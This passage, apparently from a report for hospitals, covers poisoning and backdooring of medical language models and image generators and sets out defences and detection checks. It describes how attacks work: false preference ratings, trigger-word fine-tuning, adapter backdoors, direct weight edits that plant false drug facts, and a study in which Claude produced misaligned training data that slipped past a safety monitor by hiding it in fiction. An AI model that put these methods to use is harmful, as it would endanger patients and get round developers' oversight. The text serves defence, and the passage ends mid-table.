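A false rating also changes the reward model's scores more than an honest one, because the size of each update depends on how far the rating was from the model's prediction. If the model gives an 88% probability that people will prefer the safe answer, an honest choice differs from that prediction by 12 percentage points and a false choice by 88, so the false choice moves the scores about seven times as far.

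Even a small lead in the scores can have a large effect on the language model. Developers usually add a penalty, β, that keeps the model close to its starting point. If training then reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds of the dangerous answer change as follows:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(B)}{P_{\text{new}}(A)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(B)}{P_{\text{old}}(A)} \times e^{(r(B)-r(A))/\beta}$$

If β = 0.1 and a model starts out giving one dangerous answer for every 100 safe ones, a lead of 0.41 points multiplies those odds by about 60, so the model then gives the dangerous answer more than a third of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the actual shift would probably be smaller.

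An attacker needs only 60% of the ratings on one subject to do this. If 300 of 50,000 ratings concern the drug, 180 false choices are enough, or 0.36% of the total. A backdoor is easier still, because the attacker can write all the comparisons that contain the trigger.

Estimates of how many ratings an attacker needs to poison vary widely. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, cites one experiment that planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the ratings and another that manipulated a model by flipping 0.3%. *GREAT* (2025) reports a range of 1% to 5% in earlier work, which is closer to what Rando and Tramèr needed for a finished chat model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them.

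Some of this variation comes from the type of attack. An attacker can either flip choices already in the dataset or add new comparisons (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, 2026). Someone who can see the whole dataset and target the most influential choices may need to flip very few, but an ordinary rater sees only the pairs assigned to them. None of these results is specific to medical ratings.

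False ratings can also look reasonable. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes an earlier attack, RankPoison, that flipped raters' choices so that the trained model wrote unusually long answers whenever a question began with a trigger word. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to a rater preferring the longer of two answers.

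### Reading a random sample

A hospital can have clinicians read some of its fine-tuning data before training. If *k* of the *N* examples are poisoned and a reader picks *n* at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned example is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With 100 poisoned examples in 5,000, reading 150 gives

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

At three minutes each, reviewing them takes less than eight hours. In the earlier illustration of 50 hospitals, with 250 poisoned images in a million, the same certainty requires reviewing about 12,000 images. The size of the dataset matters only because it affects the poisoned share, so review works much better on a small fine-tuning set than on a pretraining corpus.

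But the calculation assumes that the reader recognises every poisoned example. If the reader recognises only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large. The plan also has to allow for attackers who use fewer than 100 poisoned examples. This table gives the number of examples a reader must check, out of 5,000, for a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned example.

| Poisoned examples | Reader recognises all | Reader recognises half | Reader recognises one in ten |
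|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 300 | 1,480 |
| 50 | 290 | 580 | 2,910 |
| 20 | 700 | 1,390 | Not possible, even by reading all 5,000 |

Given Tan and colleagues' threshold, assuming 50 poisoned examples is more cautious than assuming 100. It means reading about 290 examples, or 580 if the reader is likely to miss half of the poisoned ones. Finding nothing in 150 examples makes a poisoned share above 2% unlikely, but if there were 50 poisoned examples, the reader would still have had about a 22% chance of drawing none.

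How many poisoned examples a reviewer recognises depends on what else is on the screen. A wrong dose, for instance, is easier to spot next to the pharmacy record than in a note on its own. Reading more examples doesn't help against clean-label poison, where each example appears to be correctly labelled.

### Poison that passes an automated screen

An automated screen can check every example instead of a sample. But most screens check for harmful content, and the poison may contain very little. Tan and colleagues added a trigger word to dangerous requests and paired each request with a one-word answer agreeing to help. After fine-tuning, Llama models often went on to give harmful answers to new dangerous requests that contained the trigger, while GPT-3.5 mostly agreed and then stopped. A filter that checks only the training answers would find nothing, because they contained no harmful information.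 A filter that checks each request together with its answer has a better chance of catching the poison, since the model should have refused.

A language model may be a poor judge of medical answers as well. When Yang, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell normal answers from harmful ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the test probably counted only the harmful answers, which would mean GPT-4 labeled nearly all of them normal. Newer models should do better, but attackers can use them too.

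In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested what happens when an attacker can repeatedly check poisoned data against the monitor meant to catch it (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*). They told the company's Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its makers didn't intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on real training data. Claude could try its data on the monitor any number of times, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the harmful behaviour in fiction and role-play.

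Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe the test as deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of the company's defences. An outsider wouldn't normally get unlimited tries against a hospital's screen, which is a good reason not to tell contributors which of their examples failed and why. A hospital also has an advantage over a general developer because it can reject anything that doesn't belong. A set of discharge summaries doesn't need fiction, although a set of practice conversations with patients might.

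*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) looks for words with a suspicious effect on the model instead of harmful content. The researchers first built attacks with triggers that fit naturally into medical text. In one, an everyday symptom word pushed a classifier with 22 possible conditions towards hypertension, as a drug company might want. In another, words about eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider and offer a booking link. The chatbot's training set had about 10,000 conversations. The researchers poisoned 5%, 8% or 10% of each dataset and averaged the results.

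The defence starts by training a temporary model on part of the suspect data. For each example with the label the attacker wants, the software deletes one word at a time and measures how far the temporary model's score for that label falls. It then averages the results for each word:

$$\text{influence}(w) = \text{average of}\ \big[\text{score with } w - \text{score without } w\big]$$

The software treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers and removes the examples that contain them and carry the suspect label. The developer then discards the temporary model and trains the real one on what remains. In the researchers' tests, the process increased training time by 19% to 32%.

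| Attack | Models | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with *SCOUT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis pushed towards hypertension | 3 small classifiers | 69–96% | 25–31% |
| Chatbot steers patients to one provider | 7 small chatbots | 31–100% (mean 76%) | 0–52% (mean 30%) |

This is a real improvement, but a backdoor that still works in a quarter of cases isn't safe for patients. Afane and colleagues' results show that their method doesn't always beat the four others they tested, although they say it does so consistently. On one of the three diagnosis classifiers, for instance, the backdoor worked less often after two of the other methods.

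A hospital would also face difficulties that the researchers didn't. The software requires the attacker's target label as an input, so a hospital that doesn't know the label would have to repeat the search for all 22 conditions. Because the cut-off is a percentile, the software also flags some words in clean data. Those words may be the most useful ones, such as "wheeze" in notes about asthma, and removing examples that contain them could make the model worse.

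Checking single words also won't reveal a trigger spread across a whole sentence. Abbas and colleagues used African American Vernacular English as the trigger, pairing questions in the dialect with toxic answers and adding them to about 4,000 ordinary examples. With 1% of the data poisoned, or roughly 40 examples, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave markedly more toxic answers to questions in the dialect. Its answers to the same questions in standard English changed relatively little. Hospital staff could easily mistake this difference for ordinary bias.

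### When clean data makes the poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that diluting doubtful data with clean data can make matters worse. One copy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, continued lists of numbers while under instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but each request mentioned the same first name, which served as the trigger. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones that the same model had written for other users, answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned the name and to none of the others.

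Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and 20 times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4%. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in three quite different settings.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger was present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
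| Outdated bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of gaming a test | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Marked digits with a false label | Other marked digits get that label | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Before any fine-tuning, 4.3% of answers were misaligned. Every training set in that experiment had 970 examples, so the diluted version contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the undiluted one, yet it had a stronger effect.

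Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data shows the model what is special about the poisoned examples. Every poisoned list has two features, the number task and the name, and training on those lists alone can't separate them. It mostly links the German to the task, so nothing happens in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task with no name and no German, which leaves the name as the best explanation. A simple statistical model gives the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary conversations:

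$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is the similarity between them, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger during training. With the researchers' illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises this to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The last result matches the number experiment, in which general instruction data produced no German.

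A hospital could create these conditions by accident. Suppose it buys a batch of notes from a vendor, all with the vendor's header, and tests the batch by fine-tuning a trial model on it alone. The trial model seems fine, so the hospital mixes the batch with its own notes, which have the same format but a different header. Mixing them creates the contrast needed for the poison to work.

No one has shown this with medical notes. Most of the experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers built themselves. Many backdoors work without any clean data, and in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, extra clean data made little difference either way. But the result is a strong reason to test the complete mixture as well as each batch. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data, though they haven't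 tested this. A hospital that does so should record each note's source in a separate file, because investigators will need it if something goes wrong.

### Choosing between the checks

| Check | Most useful against | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double annotation | False ratings and labels | Raters who work together; clean-label poison | Twice the rating work |
| Contributor limits | One person who adds many examples | Several accounts; attacks that need few examples | Lost data |
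| Influence checks | People or words that change the model's answers | Triggers that nobody tests | Extra training runs |
| Automated filters | Crude or openly harmful text | Plausible falsehoods; poison written to pass | Low |
| Reading a sample | Errors a clinician can recognise | Small amounts of poison; clean-label poison | Clinicians' time |

Double annotation means that two people rate each item without seeing each other's choice. It works well for preference ratings because a false choice about a clearly dangerous answer will usually conflict with the other rater's honest one. Honest raters often disagree on matters of taste, so the developer should also compare each rater's overall disagreement rate. Suppose honest raters disagree on 25% of pairs. Someone who rates 1,000 pairs and falsifies 100 of them will disagree with the second rater on about 30%. Chance typically shifts this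 rate by about 1.4 points, so the rater would stand out even if no single choice looked suspicious. Someone who falsified only 20 choices would disagree on about 26%, which is too close to the honest rate to stand out.

Limiting how many examples each contributor can supply can stop a backdoor only if the limit is lower than the number of examples the attack needs. With a limit of 20, an attacker who needs 50 examples must control three accounts. Such a limit is practical for a chatbot that collects ratings from thousands of users. It is much less practical for a hospital department where ten doctors wrote all 5,000 notes, because only 200 notes would remain. The hospital could instead limit how many notes each doctor contributes on any one drug or diagnosis.

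The simplest influence check is to retrain the model without one author's notes and compare the answers. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples takes little enough compute to repeat this for each of ten authors. If the model stops recommending a certain drug when one author's notes are missing, somebody should read those notes. Given Clarke and colleagues' results, the hospital should remove one author's notes at a time from the full mixture rather than train on each author's notes alone. The check won't reveal a backdoor unless the test questions happen to contain the trigger.

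For a set of 5,000 notes, it makes sense to run the automated filters first, since they cost little, and then have a clinician read about 300 of the notes that passed. For preference ratings on safety questions, it is best to have a second rater from the start, because a suitable one is hard to find months later.

If a clinician reads 300 of the 5,000 notes in a fine-tuning set and finds a poisoned one, deleting it isn't enough. The clinician has read only 6% of the set, so for each poisoned note found there are probably about 16 more among the unread notes. The hospital should postpone training and read everything from the same author, account and period.

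## Accepting a model trained by someone else

Most hospitals can't read a sample of the training data because they buy or download a finished model without it. They get files that hold the model's parameters (weights), its settings, and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. These files can also hide ordinary malware that runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats that as a separate problem, with malware scanners as the first line of defence. Those scanners don't detect harmful behaviour stored in the weights.

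The base model may have learned such behaviour from poisoned pretraining text, an add-on that adapts the model to medicine may carry it, or someone may have edited the weights directly.

### Inherited poison and add-on adapters

A vendor that fine-tunes an open model on clean medical data can still sell a poisoned product. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor from pretraining survived all the clean training that followed. The vendor often knows no more than the hospital about the base model's training data. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also cites a case in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. A hospital might test such a model on arrival, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own notes, so it should repeat its tests after any fine-tuning.

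Many vendors and volunteers distribute only an adapter, a small file of LoRA matrices that the user adds to a base model. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of them. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which a hospital might do to protect a chatbot. To a training set of 546 clean examples, Lelle added injections that contained a trigger and were labelled "benign". On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an adapter trained with 10 poisoned examples let through 1.7% of triggered injections, the same as a clean adapter. With 25, it let through all of them, yet its accuracy on ordinary test examples still matched the clean adapter's, at 95.7%. On a model with 7 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples were enough.

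A malicious adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so a hospital that verifies only the base model will miss the attack. Merging the adapter with harmless ones may not remove its backdoor. Tan and colleagues cite research in which the backdoor remained after such a merge.

### Overwriting one medical fact

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (npj Digital Medicine, 2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues changed a model's output about a drug without adding false text to its training data. Their study builds on earlier research into where language models store facts. Each layer of these models includes a block with two weight matrices. When the model processes "insulin", the first matrix helps produce a list of numbers called the key, *k*. The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into another list, the value *Wk*, which makes "hyperglycaemia" (high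 blood sugar) likely to follow "insulin treats".

To overwrite this association, the attacker first searches for a value, *v*<sub>false</sub>, that would make "hypoglycaemia" (low blood sugar) the likely ending instead. This would be a dangerous mistake, since insulin lowers blood sugar further. The attacker then changes the second matrix so that the key for insulin produces the false value:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + (v_{\text{false}} - Wk)\,u^{\top}, \qquad u^{\top}k = 1$$

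Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*<sub>false</sub>. For any other key *k*′, the output changes in proportion to *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*k*′, which the method keeps usually close to zero through its choice of *u*. The model therefore treats other drugs much as before. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the altered matrix holds about 67 million, which accounts for the paper's figure of 1.1% of the weights.

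The researchers tested 1,025 false biomedical facts, using GPT-J, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Meditron 7B, a medical model. They used GPT-4o to help write 5,125 test prompts on 928 topics. A doctor checked 50 of the entries and judged 47 fully consistent with the intended falsehood.

An earlier version of the paper, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), gives detailed results for GPT-J on a slightly different set of 1,038 facts.

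| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| False ending more probable than the true one | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| The same, with the prompt rephrased | 3.9% | 95.0% |
| Perplexity | 7.82 | 7.82 |

The falsehood also appeared in longer answers. After one edit, GPT-J described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in response to several differently worded prompts. Across the test set, the edited model's text was closer to the false statement than the original model's text in 79.8% of cases. An edit with no effect could score around 50% by chance.

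Perplexity didn't reveal the edit because hardly any of the test text concerned the altered fact. A medical exam would reveal it only if a question covered that fact. When Han and colleagues based 1,048 false statements on questions from the US medical licensing exam, the edited Llama 3's answers differed from the original model's 36.0% of the time. A buyer who had the original model's answers would notice the difference.

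This attack is model editing, not data poisoning, because nobody adds or alters a training example. Han and colleagues make the same distinction. Editing still violates training integrity, and it leaves the buyer with the same problem, a model that is wrong about one drug but otherwise performs normally. It may even suit an attacker better, because in the researchers' comparison it planted falsehoods more reliably than fine-tuning on false statements and disturbed unrelated answers less. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

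Editing a model's weights directly can plant backdoors as well as falsehoods. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies such edits in 18 models, the largest with 31.3 billion parameters.

Huynh and Hardouin had already demonstrated this kind of editing publicly in *PoisonGPT*. They edited GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name of its developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. On a benchmark of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%, but a toxicity test was unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon landing. Hugging Face disabled the page after they disclosed what they had done. Their company, Mithril Security, was developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in the problem. In a press report collected by the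 AI Incident Database, Huynh called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact".

### Signatures, records and reference copies

Someone who downloaded PoisonGPT could have detected the tampering by comparing the model's hash with one from EleutherAI. The reference hash has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a model on a web page can usually replace the hash beside it.

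A digital signature ties the hashes of a model's files to a secret key that only the publisher holds. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard way to do this for AI models. According to NVIDIA, which signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, one signature covers a list of hashes for the weights, settings, tokenizer and related files. Changing any of these files makes the check fail. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, has also brought it to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) gives guidance for both producers and buyers.

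A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the holder of the key signed them. It isn't evidence that the model was clean at that point, because a publisher can sign a model that has already learned from poisoned text. The buyer also has to know whose key it is, since the makers of PoisonGPT could have signed their model too. An adapter needs its own signature, and so does a compressed version of a model, because compression changes the weights and therefore the hash.

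The buyer should also ask for a record of the exact version and hash of every base model and adapter, the datasets used at each stage with their dates, and the source of any human ratings. This fills in the vendor's row of the data map, but the buyer has to trust the vendor that it is accurate. Huynh and Hardouin point out that nobody can confirm the record by repeating the training, which is usually too expensive and wouldn't produce identical weights because of randomness in hardware and software. Even an accurate record can list a poisoned dataset that looks harmless, such as one with Tan and colleagues' one-word answers. The record is most useful if researchers later discover that a base model is poisoned, because the hospital can then identify which of its models were built from it.

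With a reference copy of the base model, the buyer can subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{received}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

If the vendor claims the model is an unmodified open model, every difference between its weights and the published weights should be zero. One of Han and colleagues' edits would stand out as a single changed matrix, in which every row of differences is a multiple of the same list of numbers. But if the vendor has fine-tuned the whole model, nearly every matrix will have changed, and the edit will be much harder to find.

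It makes sense to ask the vendor for the base model and adapter as separate files, and to get a second copy of the base model directly from its developer. If the two copies match, everything the vendor changed is in the adapter. The comparison can't show that the developer's copy was clean, because poison from pretraining would be in both copies.

### Scanning weights for triggers

Researchers published several scans in 2026 that search for a backdoor when its trigger is unknown. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Microsoft that uses a model's tendency to memorise its poisoned examples. The scan gives the model an almost empty prompt, collects 510 outputs, and searches them for recurring phrases. It ranks these phrases by their effects on the model, such as making its answers unusually predictable. It then adds the top ten to ordinary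 questions and checks whether the answers change.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, never runs the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted base model's weights and measures how strongly the remaining changes act on each token *t*. Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the base model:

$$z(t) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,x_t \rVert - \text{average for clean models}}{\text{standard deviation for clean models}}$$

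A token with an unusually high score may be part of a trigger. The comparison with clean models is essential because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Without this comparison, the method missed three triggers that it otherwise identified.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise poisoned adapters from 20 statistics about their matrices. Lelle tested a simpler check that uses one such statistic.

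| Scan | What the buyer needs | Result | Largest model tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files and a way to recognise bad output | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response; flagged none of 13 clean models | 14 billion |
| Khilar | The base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0.5 billion |
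| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for the same base model | Classified all 100 test adapters correctly on each of three base models | 3 billion |
| Lelle | Clean and poisoned adapters for the same base model | AUC of 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.65 on a larger one | 7 billion |

These results cover a narrow range of backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 41 models all had the same trigger and the same fixed response. In a harder test, the trigger made six models write insecure code, and the scan found five of them with the help of software that recognises such code. A hospital would need similar software to recognise dangerous medical advice. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their classifier on the same two triggers it had trained on, so it may do worse on others.

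Lelle's AUC of 0.65 is not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that success on a small model may not carry over to a larger one. Resilience Media (2026) reports that TrojAI, a US government research programme, similarly found that analysing weights works less well as models become larger and more complex.

The tests also included too few clean models to establish how often the scans raise false alarms. A scan that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 clean models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test about a quarter of the time. False alarms matter because most models are presumably clean. If one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned and a scan wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will produce about 20 false alarms for every poisoned adapter. A scan that outputs a possible trigger is more useful than one that only labels the model clean or poisoned,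 because the hospital can try the trigger on the model.

Triggers based on a topic or a patient feature are harder to recover than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by a topic, and only one of 512 outputs was related to it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, could recover triggers defined by meaning from toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. A planted falsehood has no trigger, so a search for triggers would not find the nitroprusside edit.

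An attacker who knows how a scan works may be able to evade it. When Khilar trained backdoors to keep their scores low, the scan no longer identified either of the two triggers tested, although both backdoors still worked every time. Khilar also cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who builds the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. The proofs don't show that ordinary data poisoning can do the same.

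All four scans need the model's files, so a hospital that uses a commercial model only over the internet has to ask the vendor to run the scans. The vendor's report should include the name of the scan, the date and the hash of the scanned files. Without the hash, the hospital can't tell whether the vendor scanned the version it is selling.

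## Training medical image generators such as GANs

A hospital that trains its own image generator is responsible for the integrity of every scan it uses, though it doesn't have to rely on a vendor's account of the training data. Poisoned scans affect a GAN's output indirectly, because the generator never receives scans directly.

### How altered scans change the output

Suppose someone adds a small white square to the corner of 10% of a hospital's chest X-rays. Only the discriminator receives these X-rays. At the start of training, the generator draws no squares, so every image with a square is real, and the discriminator learns to score such images highly. The training software then changes the generator's parameters to raise the discriminator's scores for generated images. An image with a faint square scores slightly higher than the same image without one, so the generator begins to draw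 squares.

The formula given earlier for the best possible discriminator shows where this stops. If a share *g* of the generated images have a square, and the generator is otherwise perfect, the scores are

$$D^*(\text{square}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + g}, \qquad D^*(\text{no square}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + (1-g)}$$

| Generated images with a square | Score with a square | Score without a square |
|---|---|---|
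| 0% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.53 |

A square raises an image's score when fewer than 10% of the generator's images have one, so training makes squares more common. Above 10%, a square lowers the score and training makes squares rarer. A perfectly trained generator therefore draws the square on exactly 10% of its images, as the earlier formula for a poisoned training set predicts. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) state the same rule in *The Devil is in the GAN*.

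Some GANs translate one kind of scan into another by matching the overall distribution of the target images. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) warn that such a model can invent or erase signs of disease, such as tumours, if sick or healthy patients are over-represented among those images. They were describing an accident, but an adversary could cause it deliberately by choosing which genuine scans go into the training set, without altering any of them. This would be a form of clean-label poisoning. Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors not interpret translated images directly.

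Real GANs often fall short of the ideal case, and poisoning can have quite different results depending on what the attacker controls.

| Result | What the output looks like | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | Most or all images are distorted | Training images |
| Reproduced trigger | Images look realistic, but some contain the planted mark | Training images, and often their labels |
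| Chosen image for a chosen input | Images are normal except when the input contains a secret trigger | Usually the training procedure or the finished model |

### Triggers in the generator's input

Backdoor research on GANs began with *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020). A basic GAN's only input is a list of random numbers, so *BAAAN* put the trigger there, by setting one of the numbers to a value that normal random sampling would practically never produce.

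Their attacker controls the training and adds a second discriminator. The ordinary discriminator, *D*, compares generated images with the real training set. The extra one, *D*<sub>b</sub>, compares images generated from triggered inputs, *z*<sub>b</sub>, with a set that the attacker has chosen. Training then raises the average of the two scores:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_b(G(z_b))]$$

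The researchers tested the backdoor on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and celebrity faces. When given the trigger, the face generator produced only images of women. The backdoor hardly affected the quality of images generated without the trigger, as measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. The backdoored models' FID was 0.8% worse than a clean model's on digits and slightly better on the other two datasets.

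Rawat and colleagues tested whether poisoned data alone could plant a chosen image, and it worked badly. At least 10% of the training set had to be poison before the generator drew the attacker's image reasonably well, and by then training had become unstable and the attack was easy to notice. They had more success when they changed the loss. Their version adds a penalty for any difference between the attacker's image and what the generator draws from the triggered input:

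$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on ordinary images} + \lambda\,\lVert G(z_b) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

An attacker can add a backdoor to a finished generator without its training data. Rawat and colleagues modified StyleGAN, a well-known generator of realistic faces, to draw a stop sign for one secret input. This took less than a day on a single graphics processor, while training StyleGAN from scratch takes about 41 days on the same type of processor.

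Looking at random outputs is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. In tests on smaller models, the researchers generated a million images from each and found none that resembled the hidden one. Software that searched for an input producing the hidden image succeeded in most of the attacks, but a defender would need some idea of what to search for. Extra blocks in the model's weights revealed one kind of attack on the small models, but not on StyleGAN.

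This backdoor is a fairly minor threat to a hospital that generates synthetic scans from its own random numbers, because the trigger will almost never come up by chance. The threat is greater if an attacker can predict those numbers. Rawat and colleagues point out that a malicious supplier could provide sample code that sets the random number generator to a known state, so a hospital should choose its own starting value, or seed. The backdoor is a bigger problem in generators that take text prompts, since an ordinary user might type the trigger.

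### One malicious hospital out of four

Jin and Li studied an attacker with much less control, a hospital that can alter its own scans but must run the training software as instructed. They simulated four hospitals, one of them malicious, training a conditional GAN through federated learning.

They used two public datasets. One had 3,297 photographs of skin lesions, 1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant, and the other had 5,856 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. The researchers divided each dataset equally and at random among the four hospitals. They then pasted the same patch onto the lower right corner of every training image at the malicious hospital. The patch was a random coloured pattern on the skin photographs and a white square on the X-rays. It came in three sizes, which covered 0.39%, 1.56% and 6.25% of the image. (The paper rounds the smallest to 0.5%.)

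Each hospital kept its own discriminator because a shared one might leak details of patients' scans. The hospitals sent only their generators to the central server, which averaged the generators' parameters 200 times during training.

All the generator's output deteriorated. A perfect generator trained on the pooled images would have drawn the patch on a quarter of its output, matching the share of training images that had it, but this assumes a single discriminator that sees every image. The only real images the malicious hospital's discriminator saw were patched. The generator it received from the server each round had been trained mostly by hospitals without the patch, so this discriminator could tell real images from generated ones by the corner alone. Jin and Li's earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), reports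 that its loss fell close to zero almost immediately, while the losses of the honest hospitals' discriminators kept fluctuating.

A discriminator that is always right is a poor teacher. The generator learns from how its score changes when the image changes slightly. If *s* is the discriminator's raw output, before the software converts it into a probability *D*, then

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log(1 - D) = -D$$

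When the discriminator gives generated images a probability of 0.5, this signal has a strength of 0.5. At a probability of 0.001, it is 500 times weaker, and the remaining signal relates to the corner of the image rather than the lungs. A weak signal alone would leave the generator unchanged. But Jin and Li used the Adam optimiser, which rescales weak signals so that each step stays about the same size. This may be why the generator changed in the wrong direction instead of staying the same.

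The damage spreads when the server averages the parameters. The malicious hospital contributes a quarter of each average, and every hospital starts the next round from that average. Because each parameter affects many images, the malicious hospital's contribution can spoil all the images, not just a quarter of them.

In the 2022 experiments, which used 1,000 skin photographs per hospital, the smallest patch raised the FID from 122 to 394. In the later study, the middle-sized patch raised LPIPS, a measure of how different the generated images looked from real ones, by 54% for benign skin lesions and by 65% for normal X-rays. Bigger patches weren't consistently more harmful, probably because the patch affects the generator only through the discriminator.

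Jin and Li also trained a diagnostic classifier on up to 500 real images of each class, with or without 1,000 generated ones. With 500 real skin photographs per class, accuracy was 73%, and adding images from a generator protected by their defence raised it to 80%. Adding images from the attacked generator gave the worst accuracy of all on X-rays, and also on skin lesions once there were more than 200 real photographs per class.

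This is availability poisoning, although the paper calls it a backdoor attack. The patch doesn't activate anything in the finished generator, and anyone who looked at the generated images would notice that something had gone wrong. A hospital consortium would be more likely to lose months of work than to harm patients.

The same failure might also happen by accident. Many hospitals add a label or marker in the same place on every scan, and Jin and Li show public skin and endoscopy images with marks that resemble triggers. Cropping or covering such marks at every hospital before training would be a simple precaution, but it wouldn't remove a patch that an attacker had placed over the anatomy.

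### How FedDetect lowers a hospital's weight

Jin and Li's defence, FedDetect, uses the malicious hospital's unusual loss to identify it. After ten rounds of ordinary training, each hospital begins reporting its generator's loss along with the parameters. The server runs an isolation forest on these losses, a method that repeatedly splits the numbers at random points. A number far from the rest is usually isolated after very few splits, and the server flags the hospital that reported it.

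If the server flags fewer than half of the hospitals, it reduces the weight of each flagged one in the average. The weight *w* shrinks by a factor that depends on *c*, the number of times the server has flagged that hospital so far:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times d^{\,c}$$

The researchers set *d* to 0.9 for skin photographs and 0.8 for X-rays. The server then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The reductions accumulate, so after *k* flags the hospital's weight relative to an unflagged one is

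$$d^{\,1+2+\dots+k} = d^{\,k(k+1)/2}$$

With *d* = 0.9, one hospital's share of an average across four hospitals falls from 25% to 6.4% after five flags and to 0.1% after ten.

The table compares FedDetect with other defences against the middle-sized patch. It gives the LPIPS score averaged over the two classes in each dataset, where a lower score is better.

| Defence | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
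|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Attack, no defence | 1.04 | 0.63 |
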